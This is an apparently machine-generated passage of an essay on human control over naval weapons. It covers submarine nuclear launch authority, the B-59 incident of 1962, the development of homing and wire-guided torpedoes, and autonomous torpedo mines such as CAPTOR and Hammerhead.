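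Forces News lists four instructions that a Prime Minister is thought to choose from when writing the letter to a submarine's commander: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgement, or place the submarine under American or Australian command. The list has no official backing. Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains* that the Ministry of Defence said in 2026 that it held no documents on the options. If a Prime Minister left the decision to the commander's judgement, that officer would decide whether to use nuclear weapons with no government left to consult.

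### B-59 on 27 October 1962

The evidence about B-59 is less clear-cut than the popular story, in which its captain, Valentin Savitsky, wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships and Arkhipov refused to consent. The story spread from a conference in Havana in October 2002, where Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a private research institute in Washington, said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". The Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes him introducing the line as a "sound bite".

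B-59's crew knew little about the crisis. According to Arkhipov, contact with Moscow was unreliable and the submarine crews got most of their news from snatches of American public radio. They knew the situation was tense, but they did not learn how close war had been until they returned home.

On 24 October the US Navy issued a notice that its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges as a signal to surface, and the State Department passed it to Moscow. The Soviet captains later said they never received it, according to the National Security Archive (2012), but Peace News states that B-59 did. Even a crew that had read the notice might not have been able to tell a harmless charge from a real one.

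Accounts of the captain's authority over the nuclear torpedo also conflict. The rule that Arkhipov quoted covers only conventional weapons. The National Security Archive reports spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. But according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), the officer guarding the torpedo on B-130 told his captain that nobody could arm it without permission from headquarters. In the usual story, the captain needed the consent of all the senior officers on board. National Geographic's *You (and almost everyone you know) owe your life to this man* repeats this version but warns that the details are controversial. If the officer on B-130 was right, Savitsky needed permission from Moscow regardless of Arkhipov's view.

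Vadim Orlov, who led B-59's radio intercept team, gave the best-known account of the day. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*, he describes explosions beside the hull, temperatures of 45 to 60°C and men fainting from the heat and bad air. Savitsky could not reach Moscow. He ordered the nuclear torpedo made ready, shouting that the war might already have started. He then consulted Arkhipov and the political officer and decided to surface.

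Other witnesses describe a crisis after the boat had surfaced that night. American aircraft flew low over it with searchlights and fired their cannon nearby. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded a different submarine, said in 2012 that Savitsky took this for an attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still up on the conning tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called the captain back. In Ketov's version, the order never reached the torpedo officer. Two officers who were aboard, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also recalled such an order. Peace News, drawing on the historian Serhii Plokhy, reports that both remembered an earlier one while the boat was submerged.

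The National Security Archive (2022) points out that none of these four men saw what happened between Savitsky and Arkhipov on the tower. Arkhipov was there, but in his talk he mentioned neither the nuclear torpedo nor his own part. He said that the searchlights dazzled Savitsky so badly that he could not give any orders, and that when Savitsky's eyes recovered, he could see the aircraft firing past the boat. This does not fit Ketov's account of an order to dive. But Arkhipov was defending the navy's reputation against a newspaper story that had angered him, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing happened. The other captains, who also had reputations to protect, did not believe that Savitsky would have given the order Orlov described.

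Savitsky probably called for the torpedo at least once, since three men aboard said so. No one knows how close he came to firing it. Orlov himself thought an accident among exhausted men and failing equipment was a greater danger than a deliberate launch. In popular versions of the story, Arkhipov is often the commander of the flotilla, but Dubivko names the brigade's commander as Vitaly Agafonov, who was aboard Ketov's boat.

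### What crews noticed, refused and got wrong

In both Ketov's account and Arkhipov's, the danger passed when someone looked again and saw that the Americans were not attacking. The orders did not cover aircraft firing past a submarine to frighten it. A weapon with a fixed rule to fire when attacked would have held fire only if its designer had foreseen that case or its sensors could distinguish warning fire from an attack.

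In a published reply to Gower, Forsyth writes that he and his captain agreed before a patrol not to fire without positive signs that Britain was under attack. They would listen to the BBC, and if *The Archers*, a radio serial about country life, was on as usual, they would pause and perhaps break radio silence to ask. Surfacing or transmitting would have ended the boat's concealment, but the crew could weigh that against the risk of starting a nuclear war.

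Gower called this insubordination and a "gaping hole" in British and NATO security. He has a point, because a crew that can refuse a mistaken order can also refuse a valid one, and deterrence depends on an enemy expecting obedience. *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (Sagalyn, 2015) reports the orthodox view from the captain of USS Pennsylvania, who said after a launch drill Sagalyn witnessed that nobody aboard wanted a launch, but "if tasked, we are going to execute that mission". This argument would not arise with a nuclear-armed uncrewed vehicle, because it would have no crew to refuse an order.

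According to Gower, a British captain does not know what targets the Prime Minister has chosen, so the captain can question whether the order is genuine or whether a war is really under way, but not whether the target is lawful. Gower argues that this ignorance relieves the captain of legal responsibility. Forsyth replies that the captain still chooses whether to turn his key, and that under the principles drawn from the Nuremberg trials, a superior's order does not excuse a person who had a moral choice. No court has had to rule on this disagreement.

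Officers sometimes have to answer for what they did at sea. When Dubivko returned, a naval commission accused him of breaking secrecy and ignoring the standard instructions for avoiding pursuers. He objected that the commission took no account of the conditions. The navy's commander-in-chief agreed and wrote that the captains should not be punished, while a deputy defence minister reportedly said that he would rather have sunk than surfaced. At Nuremberg the judges convicted Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, on charges that included unrestricted submarine warfare, but gave him no prison time for that part, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). Such accountability is uneven and comes too late for the victims, but an inquiry can at least ask a captain, unlike a mine, what he saw and why he acted.

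Isolation also impairs crews' judgment. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that unreliable communications and failing equipment may have led the Soviet captains to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Dubivko was wrong about B-130 because he trusted an outdated report, much as a mine keeps using the signatures it carried when it entered the water.

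Crews also have less evidence about their targets than they used to. In 1982 the British submarine HMS Conqueror came to periscope depth at least five times while tracking the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano, and sank it from about 2,000 yards. According to the Lieber Institute's article, a captain who tried this against a modern anti-submarine warship would probably die. Captains now have to fire from further away and identify targets by sound alone, in seas where shipping traffic has more than tripled since 1992. They have much the same kind of evidence as CAPTOR's electronics had, though they can still wait, move to get a better bearing, or decide not to fire.

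## Homing and wire-guided torpedoes

A 40-knot torpedo needs about eight minutes to cover 10 km, and in that time a 20-knot ship moves 5 km. A submarine crew therefore has to aim where it expects the ship to be. If the crew overestimates the ship's speed by 2 knots, the torpedo crosses the ship's track 500 m too far ahead, and few warships are longer than 200 m. Even from 2 km away, the same mistake causes a 100 m error, about the length of a wartime escort. The ship may also turn after the crew has fired, and for most of the torpedo's history the crew had no way to send a correction.

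Engineers began by making torpedoes run straighter. Adding a gyroscope to the US Navy's early torpedoes cut their maximum sideways error from 24 yards to 8, when their range was only 800 yards, according to Jolie (1978), in *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Torpedo Development*. Burke (2017), in *Torpedoes and Their Impact on Naval Warfare*, calls the gyroscope-steered torpedo the first modern guided missile. But a torpedo that held its course would still miss a ship that changed course, so crews fired several in a spread. American submarines fired about 14,750 torpedoes in the Second World War and sank 1,314 ships, or about one for every 11 torpedoes.

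Germany also tried torpedoes that ran in a pattern through convoys. *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a British wartime intelligence handbook, describes the "Fat" torpedo, which ran straight for a set distance and then went back and forth in legs of 900 or 1,640 yards, drifting sideways at 5 to 7 knots. A later version, "Lut", could drift in any direction the crew chose. These torpedoes could not detect a ship at a distance, so they hit whatever happened to cross their path.

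A homing torpedo steers itself towards a target that its own sensors have detected. The crew only has to get it close enough for the sensors to pick up the ship.

### Steering by sound

*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* gives the fullest account of how a wartime homing torpedo worked. It describes what engineers found inside two German T5 torpedoes that the US Navy captured aboard the submarine U-505 in June 1944. It is a chapter of *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II*, a Navy study that Sternhell and Thorndike edited in 1946.

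The T5 had two hydrophones behind its plastic nose, one pointing 30 degrees to the left and the other 30 degrees to the right. A ship to the left sounded louder in the left hydrophone. An amplifier switched between the two 108 times a second, and when one side was louder by 2 or 3 decibels, the rudder went hard over to that side. It stayed there until the ship had passed across the nose and become louder on the other side, so the torpedo approached in a slight weave. Because the circuit compared the two sides and ignored the overall volume, it worked on faint, distant ships as well as on loud, nearby ones.

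This method is called passive homing, since the torpedo makes no sound to find the target. A ship's propellers are usually its loudest part, so the T5 headed for the stern. A torpedo fired from ahead of the ship often could not turn tightly enough and missed on its first pass, but it would circle until the ship was in front of it again. The American analysts calculated that a T5 would hit an undefended ship by its third pass at the latest.

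Speed was a problem for the designers because a fast torpedo's own noise drowns out the target. The T5 ran at 24.5 knots in a straight line. In trials against a destroyer escort, weaving cut its effective speed to about 19.5 knots, so a ship doing 20 knots could usually escape. A ship could also slow down to make less noise. The torpedo had to be five times closer to detect a ship at 7 knots than one at 15, though a slow ship was an easier target for ordinary torpedoes.

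No crew firing a T5 could know exactly how close the torpedo had to get to a ship to home on it, because that distance depended on how noisy the ship was and how well the water carried the sound. The British handbook estimated about 300 yards for an escort at 15 knots. In the American trials the distance was certainly more than 600 yards, and on one run the torpedo turned towards the ship from about 1,500. A captain could set the torpedo's course exactly, but he could only estimate the area in which it might find a target.

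Passive homing also fails against a submarine lying silent on the seabed. In active homing, the torpedo sends out pulses of sound and steers towards the echo. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, compares this to radar. An echo from 750 m away returns one second after the pulse is sent. General Electric began developing the first American active-homing torpedo, the Mk 32, in 1942, but only about ten were complete when the war ended.

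The seabed and the surface also return echoes, so an active torpedo has to distinguish them from a submarine. The homing circuit of the post-war Mk 37 required a Doppler shift, the change in pitch that a moving object gives to an echo, before the torpedo would attack. This was an early and very crude target profile, which could distinguish moving objects from stationary ones but not enemy submarines from friendly ones.

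### The German T4 and T5

German engineers began serious experiments with homing in 1936, according to NavWeaps. Their first passive homing torpedo, the T4, made only 20 knots, which was enough to attack merchant ships. The T5 was faster because the navy wanted it for attacking the warships that escorted convoys.

Escorts were hard to hit with ordinary torpedoes because they were small, turned quickly and often headed straight for the submarine, presenting only a narrow bow. But their speed made them louder, and so easier for a homing torpedo to detect. By early 1943 the Allies knew that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo. Until captured sailors corrected them that summer, they did not expect it to be used against escorts, and they doubted that any torpedo could reach 20 knots and still be quiet enough to detect a ship.

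U-boats first used the T5 against the Allies in an attack on two Atlantic convoys, ONS 18 and ON 202, from 20 to 22 September 1943. They sank three escorts and six merchant ships and damaged another escort. T5s hit at least three of the four escorts. In a war order, the Germans claimed to have sunk 12 escorts and damaged 3.

Part of that exaggeration came from the lack of any link to the torpedo. A crew that had dived after firing could only listen for an explosion, and the British handbook lists several ways a T5 might explode without hitting anything. Rough water, a ship's wake or a nearby depth charge could set it off, and it might also explode while sinking at the end of its run. The crew heard an explosion in each case, so German commanders were judging their new weapon partly by torpedoes that had hit nothing.

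The T5's true success rate is uncertain, but both available estimates are low for a torpedo that was supposed to correct its own aim. The American analysts counted 51 probable hits by the end of the war in Europe, 32 on anti-submarine ships and 19 on merchant vessels. That would be about 8% of NavWeaps' total of roughly 640 T5s used in the war. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, estimates 77 hits from 700 torpedoes, or 11%. The analysts worked mainly from Allied ships' reports and did not yet have complete German records, so they may have missed some hits.

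A T5 hit was also less likely to sink a warship. Of the anti-submarine ships that T5s probably hit, 44% sank, compared with 84% of those hit by other torpedoes. The analysts thought this was because most T5s struck near the stern, where a crew could often contain the damage.

### The American Mk 24

The United States started its own programme in 1940 through the National Defense Research Committee, a group of civilian scientists. The programme produced a small torpedo that an aircraft could drop near a submarine that had just dived. The Navy called it Mine Mk 24 for secrecy, and its code name was Fido. Its speed of only 12 knots was enough to catch a submerged U-boat but not one running on the surface. Jolie dates its first sinking to July 1943, although other histories put it in May.

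Allied aircraft launched about 340 of them during the war, but only 204 at submarines. The rest were presumably launched at false contacts. Those 204 attacks sank 37 U-boats and damaged 18. American crews sank a U-boat in 22% of their attacks, compared with 9.5% for depth charges dropped from aircraft, according to Jolie.

That comparison makes the torpedo look more effective than it was. American crews made 142 of the attacks and sank 31 boats. The other Allied forces sank 6 boats in 62 attacks, a success rate of just under 10%, almost the same as with depth charges. Jolie attributes the American advantage to better opportunities for training. If that is right, the people who decided where and when to drop the torpedo mattered about as much as its ability to home.

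Engineers adapted the Mk 24 into the Mk 27, which submarines could use against escorts. It left the tube under its own power, which avoided the noise of an ordinary launch. One Mk 27 was as effective against an escort as a salvo of ordinary torpedoes. The larger Mk 28 performed less well than the Navy had hoped, partly because crews had little training with it. Some crews also aimed less carefully because they expected homing to correct any error.

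| Torpedo | Speed | Number fired in the war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| German T5 | 24.5 knots | About 640 | 51 probable hits |
| American Mk 24 | 12 knots | About 340, of which 204 at submarines | 37 submarines sunk, 18 damaged |
| American Mk 27 | 12 knots | About 106 | 24 ships sunk, 9 damaged |
| American Mk 28 | About 20 knots | About 14 | 4 hits |

On 14 August 1945, the day before Japan announced its surrender, USS Torsk fired a Mk 28 and a Mk 27 and sank a Japanese escort. According to *'Quiet Death'* (2026), no American submarine sank another warship with a torpedo until 2026.

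### Noisemakers

The Allies' main defence against the T5 was to tow a noisemaker louder than the ship. It was a pair of parallel steel bars or pipes that banged together as water flowed between them. Britain's version, Foxer, used two noisemakers side by side, while the United States settled on a single one, the FXR, because two were awkward to handle. At the T5's listening frequency, the last wartime FXR was about 30 dB louder than a destroyer escort, or a thousand times as powerful.

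A T5 near a ship with a noisemaker steered for the noisemaker, ran past it and circled back. The ship was in danger when the torpedo overtook the noisemaker from behind, because the ship was then directly ahead. Unless its hydrophones could still pick up the noisemaker behind it, the torpedo would carry on towards the ship and could hit it.

In 1943 the Allies did not know how the torpedo would behave, so analysts drew its possible paths by hand under different assumptions. Engineers then built a copy of the nose from a prisoner's description of the older T4, and their measurements suggested that one noisemaker would be enough. Captured T5s turned out to be far less sensitive to sound from behind than the copy, which the analysts called "a more unpleasant surprise".

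Twenty trial runs with captured torpedoes in October 1944 showed that the noisemaker gave good protection except against a shot from almost dead ahead. It worked because the torpedoes swung from side to side so widely that they never passed directly over the noisemaker, which nobody had predicted. After the war, engineers traced this to the sharp peaks in the clattering sound. With ordinary ship noise, the rudder needed a difference of 2 or 3 dB to reverse, but with a loud noisemaker it needed more than 12, so the torpedo kept turning long after it should have straightened out.

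The people who had studied the T5 most closely could not predict how it would respond to an unfamiliar sound without running it. Control over any weapon that people cannot correct after release depends on predicting its behaviour, and an enemy will try to put it in situations that its designers never tested.

Noisemakers also restricted a ship's manoeuvres, interfered with its sonar and could be heard by submarines from a long way off. Seven of the 32 anti-submarine ships that T5s probably hit were towing a noisemaker at the time. NavWeaps lists an improved German torpedo, the T11, that Foxer affected less. Sternhell and Thorndike concluded from the whole campaign that each new measure soon led to a countermeasure, so hardly any other lesson stayed valid for long.

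Decoys worked because passive homing cannot identify what is making a noise. Jolie writes that the wartime torpedoes "indiscriminately attacked the source". This weakness wasted torpedoes, and it would also endanger a neutral merchant ship that was the loudest thing nearby.

### Limits set before firing

A homing torpedo could home in on the submarine that fired it, which was the nearest vessel at launch. German headquarters twice told captains to dive deep after launching a T5, in case it came back. One theory about the wreck of U-869, off New Jersey, is that its own torpedo circled back and hit it, though others blame American escorts. The danger predated homing, and straight-running torpedoes still posed it. In October 1944, USS Tang sank after its last torpedo, a straight-running Mk 18, circled back and struck it.

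To protect the boat, designers kept the seeker (the sensors and circuits that steer a torpedo towards a target) switched off for the first part of the run. This distance was 500 m on the T5, although British intelligence estimated 700 yards, and 1,000 yards on the Mk 28. German firing tables also gave a minimum range, so that the target would still be at least 200 m in front of the torpedo when the seeker came on. If a crew fired from closer, the torpedo could run past the ship before detecting it.

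Depth limits protect vessels above or below the target. A ceiling keeps an anti-submarine torpedo from climbing high enough to hit a surface ship, and a floor keeps an anti-ship torpedo from diving towards the submarine that fired it. Depth limits work well for telling targets apart because a torpedo can measure its own depth far more reliably than it can classify a sound. They do not help if a friendly submarine is at the same depth as the enemy one, which is one reason navies assign each submarine its own area.

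The crew also chose what the torpedo would do if it lost the target. A T5 set for a ship coming towards the submarine kept circling until it picked up the sound again. If it was set for a ship moving away, it returned to its original course after several seconds of silence, because circling would have left it too far behind to catch up. British intelligence knew of a third setting that turned the homing off.

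Many later torpedoes also carry a device that guards against circular runs. It uses the gyroscope to track how far the torpedo has turned from its launch course, and shuts the motor down or makes the warhead safe if the torpedo heads back towards the submarine that fired it. The device works whatever caused the turn, whether a jammed rudder, a decoy or the sound of the submarine's propellers.

The last limit was how long a torpedo could run. A T5 could travel about 6,000 yards and ran for no more than 15 minutes, while a Mk 24 ran for about 10. A 1907 treaty requires torpedoes to become harmless once they have missed, but British intelligence did not know whether the T5 had any mechanism for this.

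A captain firing a T5 had far better grounds for his judgement than a crew laying a mine. He had seen or heard the target a few minutes earlier, he knew whether the war was still going on, and the torpedo had a range of only about 5.5 km. But he could not set the torpedo to attack a particular ship. If a louder ship came within homing range, the T5 would steer for it instead.

### Steering by wire

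The torpedo grew out of a mid-nineteenth-century Austrian officer's design for a small boat full of explosives, steered with cables. Giovanni Luppis, a captain in the Austrian navy, inherited the plans and took them to the English engineer Robert Whitehead in 1864. Two years later Whitehead had a model that ran underwater by itself, without cables. Other inventors kept a physical link to the operator. From 1887 Britain defended some of its harbours with the Brennan torpedo, which an operator on shore steered through two wires.

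Wire guidance means steering a torpedo through a cable that unwinds behind it. Germany issued a wire-guided torpedo, the T10, in 1944, but NavWeaps calls the results unsatisfactory. The US Navy converted about 120 Mk 27s in 1956 to learn the technique, and wire-guided Mk 37s followed in about 1962. The Mk 48, which American submarines carry today, has both wire guidance and homing.

The cable usually unwinds from two spools, one in the torpedo and one in the submarine's torpedo tube, so it lies still in the water and neither the torpedo nor the submarine has to drag it. Copper wires typically run for 10 to 40 km and optical fibres for 50 km or more, although navies publish few exact figures. Signals arrive almost instantly, and an image that would take hours to send by acoustic modem could travel over an optical fibre in a fraction of a second.

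The crew can use the cable to change the torpedo's course, depth and speed and to switch its seeker on or off. The torpedo sends back its position, its condition and what its sonar is detecting. If the target turns, the crew can steer the torpedo after it. If the contact proves to be a decoy or a neutral ship, the crew can direct the torpedo elsewhere or shut it down. This restores the human control between release and impact that an ordinary homing torpedo lacks.

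The crew still has to recognise the mistake from sound alone. An operator who watches a sonar display and hears what seems to be an enemy frigate will let the attack continue, even if the ship is something else.

The submarine also has to avoid sharp turns and high speeds to keep the wire intact, and it cannot close the tube's outer door or reload without cutting the wire. A captain under attack may therefore have to choose between controlling the torpedo and escaping. Aircraft cannot use wire guidance because they could not trail a wire to a torpedo in the water for long.

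When the wire breaks, many torpedoes continue on their last orders and search for the target with their own seekers. Others may shut down, depending on the type and how the crew has set it. A torpedo that continues changes from a supervised weapon to an autonomous one without anyone having decided on the change. The crew knows that the wire has broken because the data stop, but cannot tell what the torpedo does afterwards. American policy counts wire-guided munitions as manually guided, which is accurate only while the wire is intact. A prudent crew has to choose the seeker distance, depth limits and search pattern on the assumption that the wire will break.

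One US Navy torpedo, the Mk 45, relied entirely on its wire. It entered service in about 1960 with a nuclear warhead, which the Navy required to explode only when the submarine sent a signal down the wire. The torpedo had no homing, since a nuclear explosion did not need to be close to its target. If the wire broke, the torpedo was useless, but the Navy accepted that because it considered an uncontrolled nuclear explosion worse than a miss.

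### San Luis and Charlotte

The Argentine submarine San Luis had serious trouble with wire guidance during the Falklands War of 1982. It carried German SST-4 wire-guided torpedoes to attack ships and American Mk 37s to attack submarines. Its fire-control computer failed early in the patrol, so the crew calculated its attacks by hand and could guide only one torpedo at a time.

On 1 May the captain, Fernando Azcueta, fired an SST-4 at what he took to be British warships. The guidance wire broke within minutes and the torpedo hit nothing. A week later he fired a Mk 37 at a contact that may have been a submarine, a whale or nothing, and his crew heard an explosion. On the night of 10 to 11 May he attacked two British frigates. One torpedo failed to leave its tube, and the wire on another broke after about three minutes. The crew of HMS Arrow, one of the frigates, later found damage to the ship's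 towed decoy, which may mean a torpedo had reached it.

Accounts variously blame the failures on poor maintenance, wrongly connected wiring and the conditions in which the crew fired. Losing the wire early in the run prevented the crew from correcting the aim, and the SST-4s missed even though they could home on their own. The British also had trouble identifying targets, and used large numbers of homing torpedoes and depth charges on contacts that turned out not to be submarines.

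On 4 March 2026 an American submarine torpedoed the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena in international waters about 20 nautical miles off Sri Lanka. The frigate was returning from a naval exercise in India. ABC News' *US sub sinks Iranian ship by torpedo in Indian Ocean* (2026) dates the attack to Tuesday 3 March, which it still was in Washington. Just Security's *Sinking Iran's Frigate IRIS Dena and the Law of Naval Warfare* identifies the submarine as USS Charlotte and the weapon as a Mk 48. The Navy does not usually name submarines in such cases, and Ceder (2026), in *USS Charlotte crew that reportedly sank Iranian frigate awarded Navy Unit Commendation*, still called the Charlotte's role unconfirmed when its crew received the award in July. At least 80 of the frigate's estimated 180 crew died and the Sri Lankan navy rescued 32, according to Burgess (2026), in *Hegseth*.

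American officials said that the submarine fired two torpedoes and that the first missed, according to *U.S. Navy’s USS Charlotte Los Angeles-class Submarine Sank Iranian Warship* (2026). They did not explain the miss or say whether the crew was steering either torpedo by wire. The Pentagon released video of the explosion, so somebody was probably watching the frigate through the periscope. If so, the crew could identify it by sight, and the homing system mainly had to hit a target that people had already chosen. People can do less to identify and choose targets when nobody is aboard the launching vessel. In September the Royal Navy fired a Mk 48 from its uncrewed submersible Excalibur, according to Barrett (2026) in *Royal Navy successfully launches US Mk 48 torpedo from uncrewed submersible*.

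### Whether the missing link led to homing

*Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* explains that homing made the target effectively larger, because a torpedo had only to pass near a ship to have a good chance of hitting it. The T5 was meant to hit escorts, which ordinary torpedoes usually missed. Jolie's account of the American programme is about detecting and hitting submarines. Neither source says that torpedoes were given homing because nobody could communicate with them.

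Designers had another reason to make the Mk 24 a homing torpedo. An aircrew that saw a U-boat dive knew roughly where it was but not which way it had turned or how deep it had gone, and only a sensor in the water near the submarine could find it. A link to the torpedo would have been of little use, because the crew had no better information to send.

Navies kept homing after they adopted wire guidance, which suggests that the lack of a link was not their only reason for using it. The wire-guided Mk 37 kept its homing system, and the Navy still had versions with and without the wire in service in 1978. One reason to keep homing is that the torpedo can steer the last part of the run better than the crew, even with a perfect link, because it is closer to the target. An error of one degree in a submarine's sonar bearing shifts the estimated position of a ship 10 km away by 175 m. For a torpedo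 500 m from the ship, the same error amounts to 9 m.

There is also evidence that the limits of underwater communication encouraged homing. On 9 September 1943, eleven days before the T5's first Atlantic attack, German aircraft sank the Italian battleship Roma with Fritz X, a guided bomb. Both weapons had to hit a moving ship, but an airman steered the bomb by radio, which worked in the air, while the torpedo steered itself under water using a pair of hydrophones. The comparison is imperfect because the airman could watch both the bomb and the ship, while a submarine captain could not see his torpedo. The availability of radio also did not rule out homing, since the United States built a glide bomb, the Bat, that homed by its own radar in 1945.

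Like Fritz X, the Mk 45 is evidence that designers could do without autonomy where they had a communication link and a strong enough reason to rely on it. The Navy wanted a person to make the decision to detonate and did not need great accuracy, so it used a wire and left out homing.

The development records therefore support only a limited role for poor underwater communication in the choice of homing. Navies wanted homing because ships move, crews misjudge their speed and aircraft cannot see submerged submarines. The lack of a communication link ruled out the main alternative, having a person steer the weapon, for torpedoes dropped from the air and for any target beyond the reach of a cable. Once navies had chosen homing, it also meant that any restriction on what the torpedo attacked had to be set before launch.

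## Mines that detect, classify and attack

A submarine crew has usually detected a ship before it fires a torpedo. People who lay a mine have no particular ship in view, so they give the mine a rule for reacting to whatever arrives later. The oldest rule is contact. The inventor David Bushnell built the first successful sea mine in 1776, and it exploded when a hull struck it, according to the National Research Council's *Oceanography and Mine Warfare* (2000). (The council advised the US government on science.)

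In the American Civil War the Confederates used both contact mines and electrical mines, which an operator on shore set off and could leave unfired to let a friendly ship pass. The people who laid a contact mine could influence which ships it sank only by choosing its place and depth. A fishing boat will pass over a mine moored five metres down, but a battleship will hit it. Contact mines needed nobody to watch them, though, and navies came to lay mines in huge numbers. One Allied barrier in the North Sea in the First World War had 70,117 mines.

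### From contact to influence

In the Second World War, navies turned to influence mines, which react to a ship without touching it. These mines respond to the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, the noise of engines and propellers, or the drop in water pressure beneath a moving hull. An influence mine can therefore lie on the bottom of a harbour entrance and explode as a ship passes overhead.

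Which ships set off a mine depends on which of these effects it detects. A magnetic mine usually doesn't react to wooden boats. An acoustic mine reacts to a running engine regardless of whose ship it is. The pressure change depends on a ship's size and speed, and is very hard for minesweepers to imitate. A mine that requires two or three effects at once reacts to fewer vessels and is harder to set off with the noisemakers and magnetic gear that minesweepers tow.

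Designers also added arming delays and ship counters. An arming delay keeps the mine inert for a set period after laying, so the crew can get away or a commander can choose when the mine becomes dangerous. A ship counter lets a set number of ships pass before the mine will fire, which can make a channel look safe after several sweeps. The counter does not distinguish between types of ship, so if it is set to three, the fourth vessel with the right influences sets off the mine, whether it is a destroyer or a ferry.

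Many of these refinements were meant to defeat minesweepers, and sparing neutral ships seems to have been a lesser concern. The National Research Council describes an Italian seabed mine, the MP-80, whose microprocessors distinguish targets from countermeasures, and a Swedish one whose sensor logic resists sweeping. It adds that sensors can distinguish types of vessel, but a navy can use that ability to save the mine for a valuable target as easily as to protect a merchant ship.

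A mine did not need to be selective in waters where nearly all the traffic belonged to the enemy. American aircraft dropped more than 12,000 mines in Japanese harbour approaches and shipping routes, and the US Navy (2025) credits these mines with sinking 650 ships. People had selected the targets by deciding where to lay the mines. That method is much less reliable in the open ocean, where an enemy submarine shares the water with merchant ships, whales and other countries' submarines.

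### CAPTOR step by step

The United States developed CAPTOR, the encapsulated torpedo mine described at the start, to address that problem. *Encapsulated torpedo mine weapon system* (Sondheimer, 1974), a US Navy patent filed in 1972, explains how such a weapon works.

An aircraft, submarine or surface ship lays the mine. The anchor separates and the capsule floats upright above it, at a depth the crew set beforehand. A timer then keeps the sensors off for the arming delay.

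Once armed, the capsule listens silently in every direction. Its electronics filter out waves and other background noise. If something that might be a submarine remains, they switch on an active sonar, which focuses on submerged objects and screens out surface ships. If the echo comes from an object of suitable size, close enough for the torpedo to find, the capsule opens and releases the torpedo. The mine the Navy built used a Mk 46.

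The torpedo then searches with its own seeker and homes on what it finds. Machines therefore select a target twice, first in the capsule and again in the torpedo. The patent describes nothing that restricts the torpedo to the vessel the capsule detected, so if two submarines were close together, the torpedo could presumably attack the other one.

Accounts differ on how the capsule classified targets. In Sondheimer's version, it tests for noise, depth, size and range. Military Periscope, a reference service on weapons, describes a threat analyser and a library of acoustic signatures, and UNIDIR also describes pre-programmed signatures. The Navy may have added the library after the patent. The difference matters because depth and size cannot show which navy a submarine belongs to, whereas a signature might if the Navy had recorded that class of submarine and no neutral navy operated it.

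CAPTOR entered service at the end of the 1970s. The National Research Council's *Naval Mine Warfare* (2001) reported that the Navy was withdrawing most of its CAPTOR mines and keeping a small number indefinitely. In May 2025, the Navy's list of mines in service no longer included CAPTOR.

Accounts of CAPTOR's depth conflict. Military Periscope describes CAPTOR barriers in deep water. The council's 2001 report calls CAPTOR a medium-depth mine for 150 to 600 feet (46 to 183 m), but later describes it as a deep-water mine. Both descriptions could be right if the 150 to 600 feet is the depth of the capsule and "deep water" refers to the seabed below it.

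CAPTOR was meant to hold fire until a target was close enough for its torpedo to acquire, so its reach depended on the torpedo's. On endurance, the council says only that mines can stay on station round the clock for long periods. Its 2000 survey puts CAPTOR's cost at $113,000 in 1986, compared with $3.1 million for a Tomahawk cruise missile. The CAPTOR figure may be unreliable, because it seems low for a mine containing a homing torpedo and the same table lists the Harpoon, an anti-ship missile, as a surface-to-air one. The 188 Hammerheads in the Navy's latest order cost about $1.2 million each, if the whole price is for mines.

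### Russian, Chinese and newer American mines

Russia had at least two mines of this general kind by 2000, the PMK-1 and the MSHM, both listed in the council's survey. The PMK-1 has a computer and a sensor that identify a target and calculate a course to it. The MSHM, for water 60 to 300 m deep, identifies its target by sound and fires an underwater rocket at it. A rocket gives a submarine much less time to escape than a torpedo does. The rocket probably also has less time to veer toward a different vessel, so more depends on the mine's first classification.

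Much less is public about China's version. An undated US Navy training slide, republished by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), lists a "Chinese rising mine" in the same category as CAPTOR. It ranks the former Soviet states first among manufacturers, followed by China, Sweden and Japan. It describes the whole category as using passive detection first and then active sonar, the same sequence as in the American patent. There seem to be no public test results showing how often any of these mines misidentifies a vessel.

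CAPTOR's successor, Hammerhead, is moving from prototypes to production. General Dynamics won the prototype contract, worth about $93 million, in September 2021 according to Military Aerospace's *General Dynamics to provide components to torpedo-based ocean mine for anti-submarine warfare*, or in 2022 according to Naval Today's *US Navy ups Hammerhead anti-submarine mine order to enhance undersea warfare* (2026). In March 2026 the Navy ordered another $21.5 million of equipment, due by January 2027. It also announced that it would buy more mines than planned, to meet fleet requirements starting in fiscal 2027, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Navy to increase production of anti-submarine mines*. The order for 188 followed. The Navy was also acquiring a complete set of technical data for the mine during fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Navy To Increase Hammerhead Mine Orders*. This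 step normally comes before full production.

The Mk 68 Clandestine Delivered Mine is a simpler weapon. It lies on the bottom in shallow water, explodes when a ship's influence triggers it, and reuses warheads from an older mine, the Mk 67. Seapower's *Navy is Pushing Advances in Offensive Mine Warfare* reported that the Navy expected the first deliveries in 2020, but the Navy still listed the programme as developmental in May 2025. The Navy requested $179.4 million for mines, including Hammerhead and the Mk 68, in its fiscal 2026 budget, according to HigherGov's *Maritime Mines*.

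### Switching a mine on and off from a distance

Some navies can still send orders to a mine after laying it. Denmark's MTP-19 has a cable to a control unit, and an operator can control it from 12 km away or more. Sweden developed a cable-controlled mine that crews could lay quickly. Italy's Seppia, a moored influence mine for water up to 300 m deep, can also be controlled remotely, though the council's survey doesn't give the control range or the type of link. Iraq had a very large mine, meant for destroying offshore structures, that an operator could detonate remotely.

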